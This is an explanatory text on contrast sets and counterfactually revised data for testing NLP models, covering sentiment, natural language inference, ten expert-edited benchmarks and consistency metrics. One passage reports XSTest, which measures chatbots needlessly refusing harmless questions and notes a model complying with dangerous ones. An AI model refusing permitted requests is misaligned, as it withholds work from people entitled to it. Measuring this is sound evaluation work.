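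Training on both sets almost closed the gap. On original reviews, the linear model and BERT scored less than two points lower when trained on the combined data than when trained on the same number of original reviews, while the Bi-LSTM scored a point higher. The models trained on both sets also did better in almost all cases on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets.

BERT's drop was much smaller than the others'. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT was pre-trained on a larger body of text, in which the spurious patterns may not have held. Later results on the same reviews vary widely. The classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the originals showed no drop, scoring 90.2% on original and 91.7% on revised reviews. One trained by Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, fell from 77.9% to 50.1%, and adding the human revisions to its training data raised the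 two scores to 92.7% and 91.3%. Whether there is a large drop therefore depends on the classifier and its training as well as on the reviews.

### Why revised premises expose the hypothesis-only shortcut

In natural language inference, BERT did much worse on revisions. The table also includes a Bi-LSTM that was given only the hypotheses, like the classifiers that revealed SNLI's artifacts in 2018.

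| Model and training pairs | Originals | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1,670 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| BERT, 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| BERT, 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| BERT, 8,300 originals and revisions | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Hypothesis only, 500,000 originals | 69.0% | 15.4% | 53.2% |
| Hypothesis only, 8,300 originals | 60.2% | 20.5% | 46.6% |
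| Hypothesis only, 8,300 originals and revisions | 44.0% | 25.8% | 43.2% |

Training BERT on three hundred times as much data raised its accuracy on every set, but the gap between originals and revised premises grew from 32.5 to 36.1 percentage points. BERT trained only on revised premises did worse on originals, scoring 50.6% compared with 66.3% on revised premises. Nguyen and colleagues found no drop with their sentiment classifier, but here they found one, from 71.9% on originals to 43.6% on revised premises.

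The hypothesis-only model's 15.4% accuracy on revised premises is far below the third expected from guessing because revising a premise leaves the hypothesis unchanged. The model therefore gives the same answer to the original pair and both of its revisions. These three items have different labels, so it gets exactly one right. In 69.0% of cases that is the original, and the model is wrong on both revisions. In the other 31.0%, it is right on one of the two revisions. So its expected accuracy on revised premises is 31.0% ÷ 2 = 15.5%, almost exactly what Kaushik and colleagues measured.

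The same structure removes the shortcut during training. In the combined data, each original hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, so a model that sees only the hypothesis is trained to give three different labels for the same input. After retraining on these data, the hypothesis-only model's accuracy on originals fell from 69.0% to 44.0%. Part of this drop comes from using far fewer training pairs. A fairer baseline is the 60.2% accuracy of a hypothesis-only model trained on 8,300 original pairs.

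Always choosing the most common label would give 34.7%, so some clues remained. Kaushik and colleagues trace them mainly to the original pairs, because accuracy fell to 32.4% when they trained on the revisions alone. The revised hypotheses are another likely source, since each appears only once, with a single label, and the worker who wrote it knew which label to aim for. "No", already an artifact in SNLI, is among the words that workers inserted most often when turning a hypothesis into a contradiction. The model trained on 500,000 original hypotheses still scored 53.2% on the revised ones, so many of the old clues must have carried over. Removing the originals also unbalances the data, because each unrevised hypothesis then appears only with the two labels that are wrong for the original pair. This alone would lower accuracy on the originals.

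### Why "horror" and "romantic" lose their weight

Besides "romantic" and "horror", the linear model trained on the original reviews gave large weights to other words that express no opinion. "Life" and "my" counted toward a positive verdict, and "script" and "minutes" toward a negative one.

Workers had no reason to change words such as "horror" when they reversed a verdict. A review that contains "horror" therefore appears twice in the combined data, once as negative and once as positive. In the earlier genre classifier example, 450 of 500 horror reviews were negative. With their revisions there are 500 negative and 500 positive ones, so "horror" no longer predicts the verdict and giving it a weight doesn't improve the model's predictions. Workers did replace opinion words. To make negative reviews positive, they most often removed words such as "bad", "worst" and "waste" and inserted words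 such as "great", "good" and "best". "Great" therefore indicates a positive review in both the original and the revised data, and keeps its weight.

The association cancels out only when the original and revised reviews are combined. In the revisions alone, it is reversed, and 450 of the 500 horror reviews are positive. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues analysed a similar set of IMDb reviews, which experts had edited to reverse every label. They found that single words were about as strongly associated with labels in the edited reviews as in the originals. They recommend changing the label in only about half of the edits, so that the edited set is balanced on its own.

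Kaushik and colleagues also tested how well the unedited text predicts sentiment. They trained models on the original training reviews with the worker-edited passages removed, then tested them on complete reviews. The remaining text should fit either a positive or a negative review, yet the linear model was 57.8% accurate and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%. With 488 test reviews, chance would typically account for only about two points above 50%. BERT scored 49.2%, so it learned nothing useful from the remaining text, which is consistent with its small drop in accuracy on the revised reviews.

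BERT, the strongest of these models, dates from 2018, and larger language models have since overtaken it without training on the task. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right on about 90% of items from the revised SNLI data with no solved examples in its prompt. The reviews have stayed in use longer than the classifiers. *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) includes the 488 test reviews and their human revisions in a benchmark for programs that write such revisions automatically.

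## Expert-written contrast sets for ten benchmarks, 2020

In 2020, 26 researchers led by Matt Gardner of the Allen Institute for AI had experts edit test items from ten benchmarks. These included the same IMDb reviews that crowd workers had edited a year earlier to reverse their sentiment. Most of the experts had helped create the datasets they edited. The researchers used the resulting contrast sets only for testing.

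### The definition

Gardner and colleagues represent the true decision boundary as a set of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct label. The term usually means a surface that separates regions with different labels. Such a surface is hard to picture for sentences, which don't vary continuously, but the set of pairs makes sense for any kind of input.

The local decision boundary around a test item x consists of every pair whose input is close to x:

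{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is a small threshold. A contrast set is any sample from this collection, usually chosen so that y′ differs from y. A model passes a set only if it gets every item right, and its contrast consistency is the share of sets it passes.

The edits have to be small so that any artifacts in the original item remain in the edited one, just as the genre stayed the same in the rewritten film reviews.

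The definition does not specify the distance function d, and no simple formula would work. Replacing one photograph with another changes almost every pixel, yet a person may see only that there are now two dogs instead of one. Reversing the meaning of a long review requires changing many more words than reversing that of a short question. Gardner and colleagues therefore rely on experts to write inputs that are similar to the original but differ in a way that matters for the task. The experts decide both what counts as close and which nearby inputs to sample.

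In practice, nobody computes d or chooses ε, so the definition is less precise than its notation makes it look. In one BoolQ item, the question "Does the president live in the White House?" became "Did George Washington live in the White House?" According to the passage, every president since John Adams has lived there, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The two questions share most of their words but are about different people in different centuries.

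### Why dataset authors edit their own test items

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators list the abilities it is supposed to test, then draw items from the test set and edit them according to the list. They prefer the creators to crowd workers because the creators understand these abilities best and would find them hard to explain in a short set of instructions. Most edits took one to three minutes, so the work is small compared with building a dataset.

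Programs can produce paraphrases, but a program that could reliably edit an input so that its correct answer changes would usually have to be able to perform the task already.

The editors also worked without seeing any model's answers. Someone who watches a model's answers while editing will tend to make edits that fool it, and the finished set will reflect that model's quirks. Gardner and colleagues allow editors to check a model's answers to a few early edits when deciding which abilities to focus on, but not during the editing itself.

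Gardner et al. advise dataset creators to publish contrast sets with new datasets. By the time someone edits an old test set, other researchers have already drawn conclusions from its scores, and familiarity with existing models may influence the edits. Gardner et al. built all ten of their contrast sets after the datasets were released, so the same risk applies to those sets. They argue that late contrast sets are still better than an ordinary test set alone.

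Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that expert-written tests tend to concentrate on phenomena that researchers already study, and give researchers direct control over the data used to judge their own systems. But they call contrast sets a promising compromise, because the experts only add to a broad set of items that crowd workers wrote. The original items limit how narrow the test can become, though the experts still choose which edits to make.

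### How the editors built the sets

DROP is a reading comprehension benchmark about numbers and events in Wikipedia passages on American football games, census results and wars. The crowd workers who wrote its questions left several patterns. The most common answer to "How many" questions is 2, and questions about which of two events came first usually mention them in the same order as the passage. Many questions also need only one step of reasoning. The editors made three kinds of change:

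- They added reasoning steps. Football questions often had several already, such as finding the difference in yards between a team's first touchdown and its last, so the editors wrote similar questions about the other passages.
- They inverted the meaning of part of a question, replacing "shortest" with "longest" or "How many countries" with "Which countries".
- They reordered events by changing their order in the question, their order in the passage or their dates.

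The third kind directly tests whether a model relies on a shortcut. A model that always picks the event the passage mentions first will give the same answer after the two dates are swapped, even though the correct answer has changed.

In NLVR2, a model sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. The editors changed numbers, objects or properties in the sentence, turning "at least one dog" into "exactly one dog" or an orange glass into a green one. They also replaced photographs with similar ones from the web. For example, "There are more dogs on the left than the right" is true of two dogs on the left and one on the right, but it would become false if an editor replaced the right-hand photograph with one of two dogs. Because the sentence stays the same, a model that ignores the photographs cannot get both versions right, just as a hypothesis-only model fails when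 someone revises the premise.

In dependency parsing, a program identifies which word each word in a sentence depends on. Phrases that begin with a preposition are a classic difficulty. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" describes the eating, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. One editor searched four collections of parsed English sentences for similar ambiguities and changed the words after the preposition. "The clerics demanded talks with local US commanders" became "The clerics demanded talks with great urgency", which moved the phrase's attachment from the noun "talks" to the verb "demanded". The editor made 150 such changes, half from noun to verb and half from verb to noun. Few sentences allowed such a change, because some prepositions leave no choice. A phrase with "of", for example, attaches to a noun.

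Some edits leave the gold label unchanged. MATRES tests whether a model can tell which of two events in a news article happened first. In one original sentence, a Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked" as an astronaut. The editors moved the "once" clause to the front, which keeps the order of events. In another version they replaced "once" with "before", which reverses it. To pass, a model must keep its answer after the first edit and change it after the second. About half of the MATRES edits changed the order in which the sentence mentions the events, sometimes along with other changes.

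### Results on the ten benchmarks

For each benchmark, Gardner and colleagues took a model at or near the best available, trained it on the original training data, and tested it on the original and edited items. Most were pre-trained language models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned for the task. The table orders the benchmarks by how far the score fell from original to edited items, with all scores in percent.

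| Benchmark | Task | Edited items | Original score | Edited score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Count, sort or calculate from a passage | 947 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| MC-TACO | Judge answers about how long, how often or when | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| UD English | Attach prepositional phrases | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| NLVR2 | Check a sentence against two photographs | 994 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
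| ROPES | Apply a background passage to a new situation | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a passage refers to | 700 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes/no questions about a passage | 339 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES | Put two events in order | 401 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| IMDb | Classify a review as positive or negative | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Decide if an argument supports a claim | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |

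DROP and Quoref give partial credit for answers that overlap with the gold answer. Consistency is lower than either score because a mistake on any item, including the original, fails the whole set.

Every model did worse on the edited items, but the drops cannot be compared directly because the models, the edits and the number of items differ between benchmarks. Gardner and colleagues took the high consistency on IMDb and PERSPECTRUM as a sign that models already handled those tasks fairly well.

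On the IMDb reviews, BERT lost 9.6 points on the experts' edits, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had measured a loss of 5.2 points on crowd workers' revisions of the same reviews. The experts' edits may have been harder. But BERT also scored 93.8% on the original reviews in the later study and 87.4% in the earlier one, despite the same training data and setup, so some of the difference in losses could come from the training runs.

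For some benchmarks, the editors recorded the kind of change they made. In a sample of 100 edited DROP questions, the model scored 67.5% where they added reasoning steps, 53.2% where they inverted the meaning and 47.3% where they reordered events. This fits the suspicion that the model relied on the order in which events were mentioned, although each figure rests on only 25 to 38 questions. On MATRES, the model was correct on 66.5% of the edits that changed the order of mention and 60.0% of those that changed words such as "once" and "before".

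### Why the parser failed

On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed sentences, the same kind of parser attaches 95.7% of words correctly. On the 150 contrast sets, its consistency was 17.3%. The published percentages make it possible to work out how its errors were distributed:

| | Edited sentence right | Edited sentence wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 26 | 71 |
| Original wrong | 43 | 10 |

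The parser got the edited version right only 27% of the time when it had got the original right, but 81% of the time when it had got the original wrong. A parser choosing between two plausible attachments would produce this pattern if it usually made the same choice for both sentences. Gardner and colleagues conclude that, after "demanded talks with", the parser almost always chooses the same attachment, whatever words follow. The genre classifier failed for the same reason.

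An ordinary test set probably wouldn't reveal this, because a given sequence of three words rarely appears twice with different attachments, and parsing more sentences by hand is expensive. It could have given a hint, though. The parser attached 79.0% of all prepositions in the original data correctly but only 64.7% of those the editor selected, so the selected sentences were already difficult before anyone changed them.

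### Are the edited items simply harder?

If the edits had made the items harder or their labels less certain, models would do worse even without relying on artifacts, but people should do worse too. To check this, the researchers tested themselves on at least 100 original items and the same number of edited ones from each of four benchmarks. Nobody judged items they had written.

| Benchmark | People, original | People, edited | People's drop | Model's drop |
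|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3% | 93.9% | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5% | 90.3% | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| ROPES | 76.0% | 73.0% | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Quoref | 95.2% | 88.4% | 6.8 | 15.1 |

People lost fewer points than the model on all four, which counts against the objection. But with about 100 items, chance can easily move a score near 90% by five or six points. A moderate increase in difficulty could therefore have gone undetected, and on PERSPECTRUM the gap between people and the model is too small to be strong evidence. The participants were also researchers on the project, who knew what kinds of edits to expect.

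On Quoref, human scores fell by nearly half as many points as the model's. Some edits probably made the questions harder, such as those that asked for the name of a person's father instead of the person's own name, or inserted sentences between a pronoun and the name it refers to. This fits poorly with the researchers' advice that a contrast set should not introduce new challenges. Some ROPES edits contain awkward English, such as "They exchange the sugar to each other", which could confuse a model for reasons unrelated to the task.

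There are no human scores for the three benchmarks with the largest drops. For parsing, the pattern of errors is better evidence against added difficulty than a human score would be, because the parser did best on the edited sentences whose originals it had got wrong. On DROP, the extra reasoning steps should have added the most difficulty, yet they lowered the model's score least. There is no similar evidence for MC-TACO, so its drop from 38% to 14% is harder to interpret.

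A later dataset, *CREAK* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), gave a similar result. It contains 13,000 true or false claims that require both factual knowledge and common sense, such as "Harry Potter can teach classes on how to fly on a broomstick". The best model tested without access to Wikipedia scored 85.1% on the test set and 70.0% on a contrast set. The human participants were again the researchers themselves. Individually, they averaged 96.3% on ordinary claims and 92.2% on the contrast set, but their majority vote was right 99.0% of the time on both. The edited claims were therefore slightly easier to get wrong, but their labels were not in doubt.

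### Why passing a contrast set proves little

Contrast sets have what Gardner and colleagues call negative predictive power. A failure shows that a model's decision boundary is wrong near a particular item, but a pass does not show that the boundary is right, because editors can write only a few of the possible nearby inputs. A model might correctly classify a review after "tedious" is changed to "gripping" and still misread a sarcastic version of the same review.

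Consistency is therefore an upper bound, because adding an item to a set can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse. To keep the bound from being too high, the researchers started from ordinary test items and didn't train the models on contrast sets. Such training could have taught a model the editors' habits, which would be a new kind of artifact.

The argument applies to any test for a specific fault. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, had already made the same argument about hypothesis-only classifiers, which many researchers used to check whether a dataset was free of artifacts. They built a version of SNLI in which each hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is the name of the label. A hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance on this dataset, but any model that uses the premise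 can get every answer right without understanding anything.

They then looked for a similar problem in the real SNLI. Giving a hypothesis-only classifier just the last noun of the premise as well raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. It solved 15% of the items that had counted as hard because the hypothesis alone was not enough to label them. For instance, it correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction after seeing only the word "camera" from the premise, presumably because people in photo captions tend to smile at cameras.

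A model with high contrast consistency has avoided the shortcuts that the editors thought of, but may still use others. Failures are stronger evidence than successes, but only if the gold labels are correct. People got 27% of the edited ROPES items wrong, so a single model failure on that benchmark is weaker evidence than one on IMDb.

### Did new datasets include contrast sets?

Gardner and colleagues recommended that contrast sets become standard practice, and some new datasets included them. For CREAK, the researchers picked 100 claims and wrote a true and a false version of each. *HateCheck* (2020), a test suite for programs that detect hate speech, pairs hateful statements with harmless ones that differ minimally, such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants". *Learning from the Worst* (2020) used HateCheck to test a series of detectors. One recognised 91% of the hateful statements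 but only 67% of the harmless ones. Testing it on hateful statements alone would not have revealed this weakness.

The idea also spread to tests of chatbot safety. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, to measure how often chatbots needlessly refuse them. They edited these into 200 questions that a chatbot should refuse, for example by changing "kill a Python process" (stopping a computer program) to "kill a person". A model from the company Mistral complied with even the most dangerous questions, so its score on the harmless ones, 98.4% fully answered, would be misleading by itself. Röttger and colleagues say the dangerous questions serve mainly to validate the other results and are not a complete safety test.

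Other benchmarks got contrast sets later or not at all. GQA, a 2019 benchmark of questions about images, got its contrast sets from the program described in *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (2021). According to *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), experts had not written any for SNLI, even though artifacts in that dataset had done much to motivate the method.

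Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, found that contrast sets still exposed serious weaknesses in a newer model, and asked why so few researchers used them. They noted that popular benchmarks such as MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, consisted only of independent items, and proposed making contrastive versions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, and they still recommended including variations of the same item in their checklist for new benchmarks. They did not count how many of the 445 came with contrast sets, so the overall share remains unknown.

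## Scoring a contrast set: consistency and its limits

On the ten benchmarks that Gardner and colleagues edited, contrast consistency ranged from 8.0% to 78.8%. These figures are hard to interpret on their own, because consistency depends on the number of items in each set and on the model's overall accuracy. Two models with the same consistency can behave very differently.

### The formula

For any collection of contrast sets,

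consistency = (number of sets in which the model answers every item correctly) ÷ (number of sets)

Average accuracy divides the number of correct answers by the number of items and ignores which set each item belongs to. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, illustrate the difference with imaginary models tested on five pairs, including these three:

| Model | Pairs with both right | One right | None right | Accuracy | Consistency |
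|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4/10 | 2/5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7/10 | 2/5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7/10 | 3/5 |

B gets three more items right than A without completing another pair. C has the same accuracy as B but completes one more.

The formula works only when each answer is either right or wrong. For tasks with partial credit, *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving each set the score of its worst item. With right-or-wrong scoring, this "group score" is the same as consistency.

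Other researchers use "consistency" for giving the same answer to several paraphrases, whether or not it is correct. Contrast consistency always requires correct answers.

### What guessing would score

A model that guesses randomly on yes/no items gets all *k* items in a set right with probability (1/2)ᵏ. This is 25% for pairs and 12.5% for triples, so consistencies from sets of different sizes can't be compared directly. The IMDb sets of Gardner and colleagues are pairs, while their BoolQ sets average nearly six items. A random guesser would pass only 1.6% of six-item sets, so comparing the 59.0% on BoolQ with the 77.8% on IMDb understates how far the BoolQ result is above chance. Large sets also make the estimate less precise. The 339 edited BoolQ questions form only 70 sets, so the margin of error is about 12 points either way.

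A model can also guess by always giving the same answer, which gets half the items right in pairs with opposite labels but passes none of the pairs. *Lost with a Map* (2026), which tests whether models keep track of changing information in a conversation, reports a similar pattern. A small Qwen model chose the currently valid value in 43.4% of items but got both versions right in only 2.7% of pairs. A larger Llama model passed 72.1% of the pairs. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses joint scoring for the same reason. To pass, a model must solve a sound problem and reject its flawed version, so a model that accepts or rejects everything passes no pairs. Five models that had been warned about flaws passed 39 of 45 pairs.

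### How accuracy limits consistency

Suppose a test has *n* pairs and a model gets *a* of the 2*n* items right. Each consistent pair uses up two correct answers, so there can be at most *a*/2 of them, rounded down. For the minimum, count the errors. There are 2*n* − *a*, and each can spoil at most one pair, which leaves at least *n* − (2*n* − *a*) = *a* − *n* pairs intact. If *a* is smaller than *n*, the minimum is zero. Therefore

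max(0, *a* − *n*) ≤ consistent pairs ≤ ⌊*a*/2⌋

With 100 pairs and 75% accuracy, the number of consistent pairs must be between 50 and 75. At 95% accuracy, it must be between 90 and 95, so consistency can add little information beyond accuracy.

Knowing the accuracy on each half of the test narrows the range of possible consistency scores. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) shows that if a model's accuracy is A₀ on one half and A₁ on the other, its consistency lies between max(0, A₀ + A₁ − 1) and the smaller of A₀ and A₁. The genre classifier scored 90% on original reviews and 10% on edited ones, so it could have passed at most 10% of pairs. It passed none.

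Given BERT's accuracies of 93.8% and 84.2% on the IMDb reviews, its consistency must lie between 78.0% and 84.2%. The published consistency of 77.8% is just below this range, so at least one of the three figures must be slightly off. Even so, BERT can hardly ever have got both reviews in a pair wrong. Its consistency could hardly have been lower given the two high accuracies, so it only reflects them, although Gardner and colleagues took it as a good sign.

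### Relative consistency

Johnson and Marasović wanted to know whether a model's correct answers fall in the same pairs more often than chance would produce. Their measure, relative consistency, considers every way of distributing *a* correct answers over the 2*n* items. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the total is

M(*a*) = C(2*n*, *a*)

The number of these arrangements with exactly *c* consistent pairs is

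m(*c*, *a*) = C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *a* − 2*c*) × 2^(*a* − 2*c*)

The first factor chooses the consistent pairs. They account for 2*c* correct answers, and the remaining *a* − 2*c* must all go to different pairs, because two in the same pair would make it consistent. The second factor chooses those pairs, and the third decides which of the two items in each is correct. Relative consistency is the share of all arrangements that have *c* or fewer consistent pairs:

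RC(*c*, *a*) = [sum of m(*i*, *a*) for every possible *i* up to *c*] ÷ M(*a*)

Four correct answers can be spread across three pairs in C(6, 4) = 15 ways. Twelve of these arrangements have one consistent pair (3 × 1 × 4) and three have two (3 × 1 × 1). A model with one consistent pair has a relative consistency of 12/15, or 80%, even though one is the fewest possible, because ties count in the model's favour. This matters a lot on tiny tests and much less on large ones.

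Johnson and Marasović compare two imaginary models on 100 pairs:

| Correct answers | Possible consistent pairs | Average over all arrangements | Model's consistent pairs | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 of 200 | 30 to 65 | 42.1 | 45 | 93.0% |
| 150 of 200 | 50 to 75 | 56.2 | 55 | 37.1% |

The averages are almost exactly the square of the accuracy (0.65² is 42.25% and 0.75² is 56.25%), because that is about how often two randomly chosen items are both right. With 130 correct answers, about 98% of arrangements have between 37 and 47 consistent pairs, so three pairs above average is a noticeable difference.

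Johnson and Marasović point out that the second model is still the better one to use. The comparison is meant for researchers who want to know which of two training methods makes a model more likely to get related items right together.

Two simpler measures rank the models in opposite order. One is where a model's consistency falls within the range possible at its accuracy, which is 43% of the way up for the first model and 20% for the second. The other is the share of fully correct pairs among those with at least one correct answer, which is 53% for the first model and 58% for the second. Neither measure shows whether a result is above or below chance.

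Applied to four of the contrast sets from 2020, relative consistency separates two scores that look alike:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Average accuracy | Accuracy squared | Consistency | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 150 | 55.3% | 30.6% | 17.3% | near 0% |
| ROPES | 974 | 40.1% | 16.1% | 17.6% | 97.8% |
| MC-TACO | 646 | 26.0% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 95.2% |
| PERSPECTRUM | 217 | 88.0% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 97.6% |

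The parser usually chose the same attachment for both sentences, so it passed far fewer pairs than expected from its accuracy, and fewer than the 25% expected from choosing between the two attachments at random. The ROPES model had lower accuracy, but its correct answers came in pairs slightly more often than they would by chance.

### What the measure assumes

Relative consistency treats all items as equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is unrealistic. Suppose a model gets 95% of items right in 50 easy pairs and 35% in 50 hard ones, and its two answers in each pair are independent. Its overall accuracy is 65%, but it passes about 51 pairs instead of the 42 expected if all items were equally difficult, because its correct answers are concentrated in the easy pairs. Its relative consistency would exceed 99% even though it has no special tendency to get related items right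 together.

Differences within pairs have the opposite effect. If the model gets 90% of the originals and 40% of the edited items right, its accuracy is again 65%, but it passes only about 36 pairs, and its relative consistency falls to about 1%.

Unequal difficulty can't explain the parser's consistency of 17.3%. If its errors were unrelated, its accuracies of 64.7% and 46.0% would give a consistency of 29.8%, and a mixture of easy and hard pairs would raise that figure. The ROPES result is much weaker evidence, since its consistency is only 1.5 points above the square of its accuracy, and differences in difficulty between passages could account for that gap.

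Like a significance level, the measure also becomes more extreme as the number of pairs grows, even if the percentages stay the same. With 100 pairs instead of 974, a result like the one on ROPES would give a relative consistency of roughly 85%.

Small changes in accuracy can also change relative consistency a lot. Johnson and Marasović trained models on CondaQA, a set of reading questions about negation, and compared two that had the same consistency on one kind of edit, 42.86%. One had an accuracy of 66.84% and a relative consistency of 17%, while the other had an accuracy of 66.33% and a relative consistency of 30%. Judging by the percentages, the second model's relative consistency was higher because it got two fewer answers right out of 392.

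There are formulas for larger sets, but Johnson and Marasović advise using pairs where possible. A model that does well on two items in a larger set will probably get a high relative consistency for the whole set, even if it does poorly on the others.

### When pairs add little to accuracy

A simpler baseline for pair accuracy, the share of pairs with both items right, is the accuracy on original items multiplied by the accuracy on edited items. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) compared this baseline with the results of four language models on the film reviews that crowd workers had revised in 2019 and on pairs from HateCheck. Pair accuracy was always within 0.8 points of the product. On the reviews, DeepSeek Flash was right on 95.5% of originals and 92.0% of revisions, which gives a predicted pair accuracy of 87.9%. Its actual pair accuracy was 87.7%. Wang and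 Song conclude that pair accuracy mostly provides the same information as item accuracy.

They found φ, the correlation between errors within a pair, more useful for diagnosis. It is 1 if the model always gets both items right or both wrong, 0 if its errors are unrelated, and negative if they tend to fall in different pairs. On the reviews, φ was close to zero for every model. On HateCheck pairs that link a hateful statement to a version with altered spelling, it reached 0.55 for Hy4 Preview, which often missed both versions of statements about women. Yet the model's pair accuracy was only 0.7 points above the product of its accuracies on the two items, because it made so few errors that even a perfect correlation could have added little more than one point.

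Pair accuracy is therefore nearly redundant for models that get almost everything right, but not for all models. The parser's consistency was 12.5 points below the product of its accuracies, and its φ was about −0.5.

### Scoring Winograd twins together

The two sentences of a Winograd schema form a natural pair, but researchers usually scored each one separately. Elazar and colleagues rescored a RoBERTa model that they had fine-tuned on WinoGrande, using only sentences that had a twin:

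| Test | Sentences right | Pairs right | Sentence accuracy squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Winograd schemas | 89.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% | 51.1% |

Pair scoring lowers chance from 50% to 25%, so the drops of 10 and 13 points are less serious than they look. On the original schemas, the pair score is about what unrelated errors would produce, and on WinoGrande it is higher. The choice of sentences also affected the scores. The same model scored 78.3% on the full WinoGrande development set, so sentences that had lost their twin were easier, perhaps because of artifacts.

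Joint scoring revealed more about models without fine-tuning. Elazar and colleagues replaced the pronoun with the noun it referred to and hid the word that differs between the twins. For example, the model had to choose "large" or "small" to complete "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too …", and then again with "the suitcase is too …". On WinoGrande, RoBERTa-large got 54.9% of sentences right but got both sentences right in only 12.5% of pairs. It therefore chose the same word both times in about 85% of pairs, getting exactly one twin right. All six models they tested this way passed fewer than 25% of the WinoGrande pairs. Random choices would have done better, because the models mostly preferred one word regardless of the noun. Elazar and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as random performance.

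On the original schemas, the best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, passed 57.6% of pairs without fine-tuning. Elazar and colleagues give this result less weight because those schemas contain more artifacts. After they deleted both candidate nouns, which should make the task impossible, the fine-tuned RoBERTa still passed 40.4% of the original pairs and 31.1% of WinoGrande pairs. Joint scoring can't remove a clue that helps with both twins. The models may also have memorised famous examples such as the trophy and the suitcase.

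They concluded that much of the apparent progress came from lenient scoring, artifacts and large training sets, and that models had learned little common sense in pre-training. They conceded that the unnatural wording of some WinoGrande sentences might also explain the low scores. A preference for one word cannot explain the best later results, since GPT-4 would pass at least 75% of pairs if its 87.5% accuracy on WinoGrande held on twins.

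### Stable averages can hide changed answers

When an edit leaves the gold label unchanged, researchers often compare accuracy before and after it. Accuracy can stay the same even if the model is not robust to the edit, because as many answers may have changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

Jiang and Zhai tested consistency with descriptions of people standing in a line. The model reads statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and answers a yes/no question about the two people at the ends. A second version rewrites some statements as "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffles their order, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. Over 1,800 such pairs, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the first version and 72.0% on the second, which is not a statistically significant difference. Yet 278 answers went from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right. In lines of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered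 77.5% of the original versions correctly, but it answered both versions correctly in only 56.8% of pairs.

Counting changed answers is not enough either, because a model can give the same wrong answer both times. In lines of eight people, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers in 75.3% of pairs, but after a correction for how often it said "yes" or "no" overall, its agreement across all lengths was no better than chance. Jiang and Zhai therefore report the shares of pairs with both answers right, both wrong and exactly one right. Average accuracy equals the share with both right plus half the share with exactly one right, so many combinations produce the same average.

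Some of these changes would also have happened if the researchers had asked the same question twice, because the models choose their words partly at random. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) corrected for this in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless invented words before benchmark questions, and collected 20 answers to each question with the added text and 20 without it. They used the variation among the answers without it to estimate how much change to expect by chance, then subtracted that amount.

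Across four benchmarks, the added text changed GPT-5.4's average accuracy by at most 2.1 points, which was the size of the drop on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on individual MMLU-Pro questions changed more, moving up or down by an average of 4.6 points. A minority of questions accounted for most of this movement, and accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 26.2 points. The affected questions differed between models, with an average correlation of zero on MMLU-Pro, so the questions themselves are of little use for predicting where a model will fail. Letting GPT-5.4 reason briefly before answering removed much of the instability, though accuracy on some questions still fell sharply.

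Smaller edits have similar effects. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making edits that preserve meaning, swapped easily confused words in science questions. Each model's accuracy hardly changed, but about fifty of its answers did. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) also found stable accuracy on edited logic problems, but answers to problems from a law school admission test still flipped. This happened even with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reasons before it answers, though its answers to simpler ordering puzzles barely changed.

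## How contrast sets differ from adversarial examples

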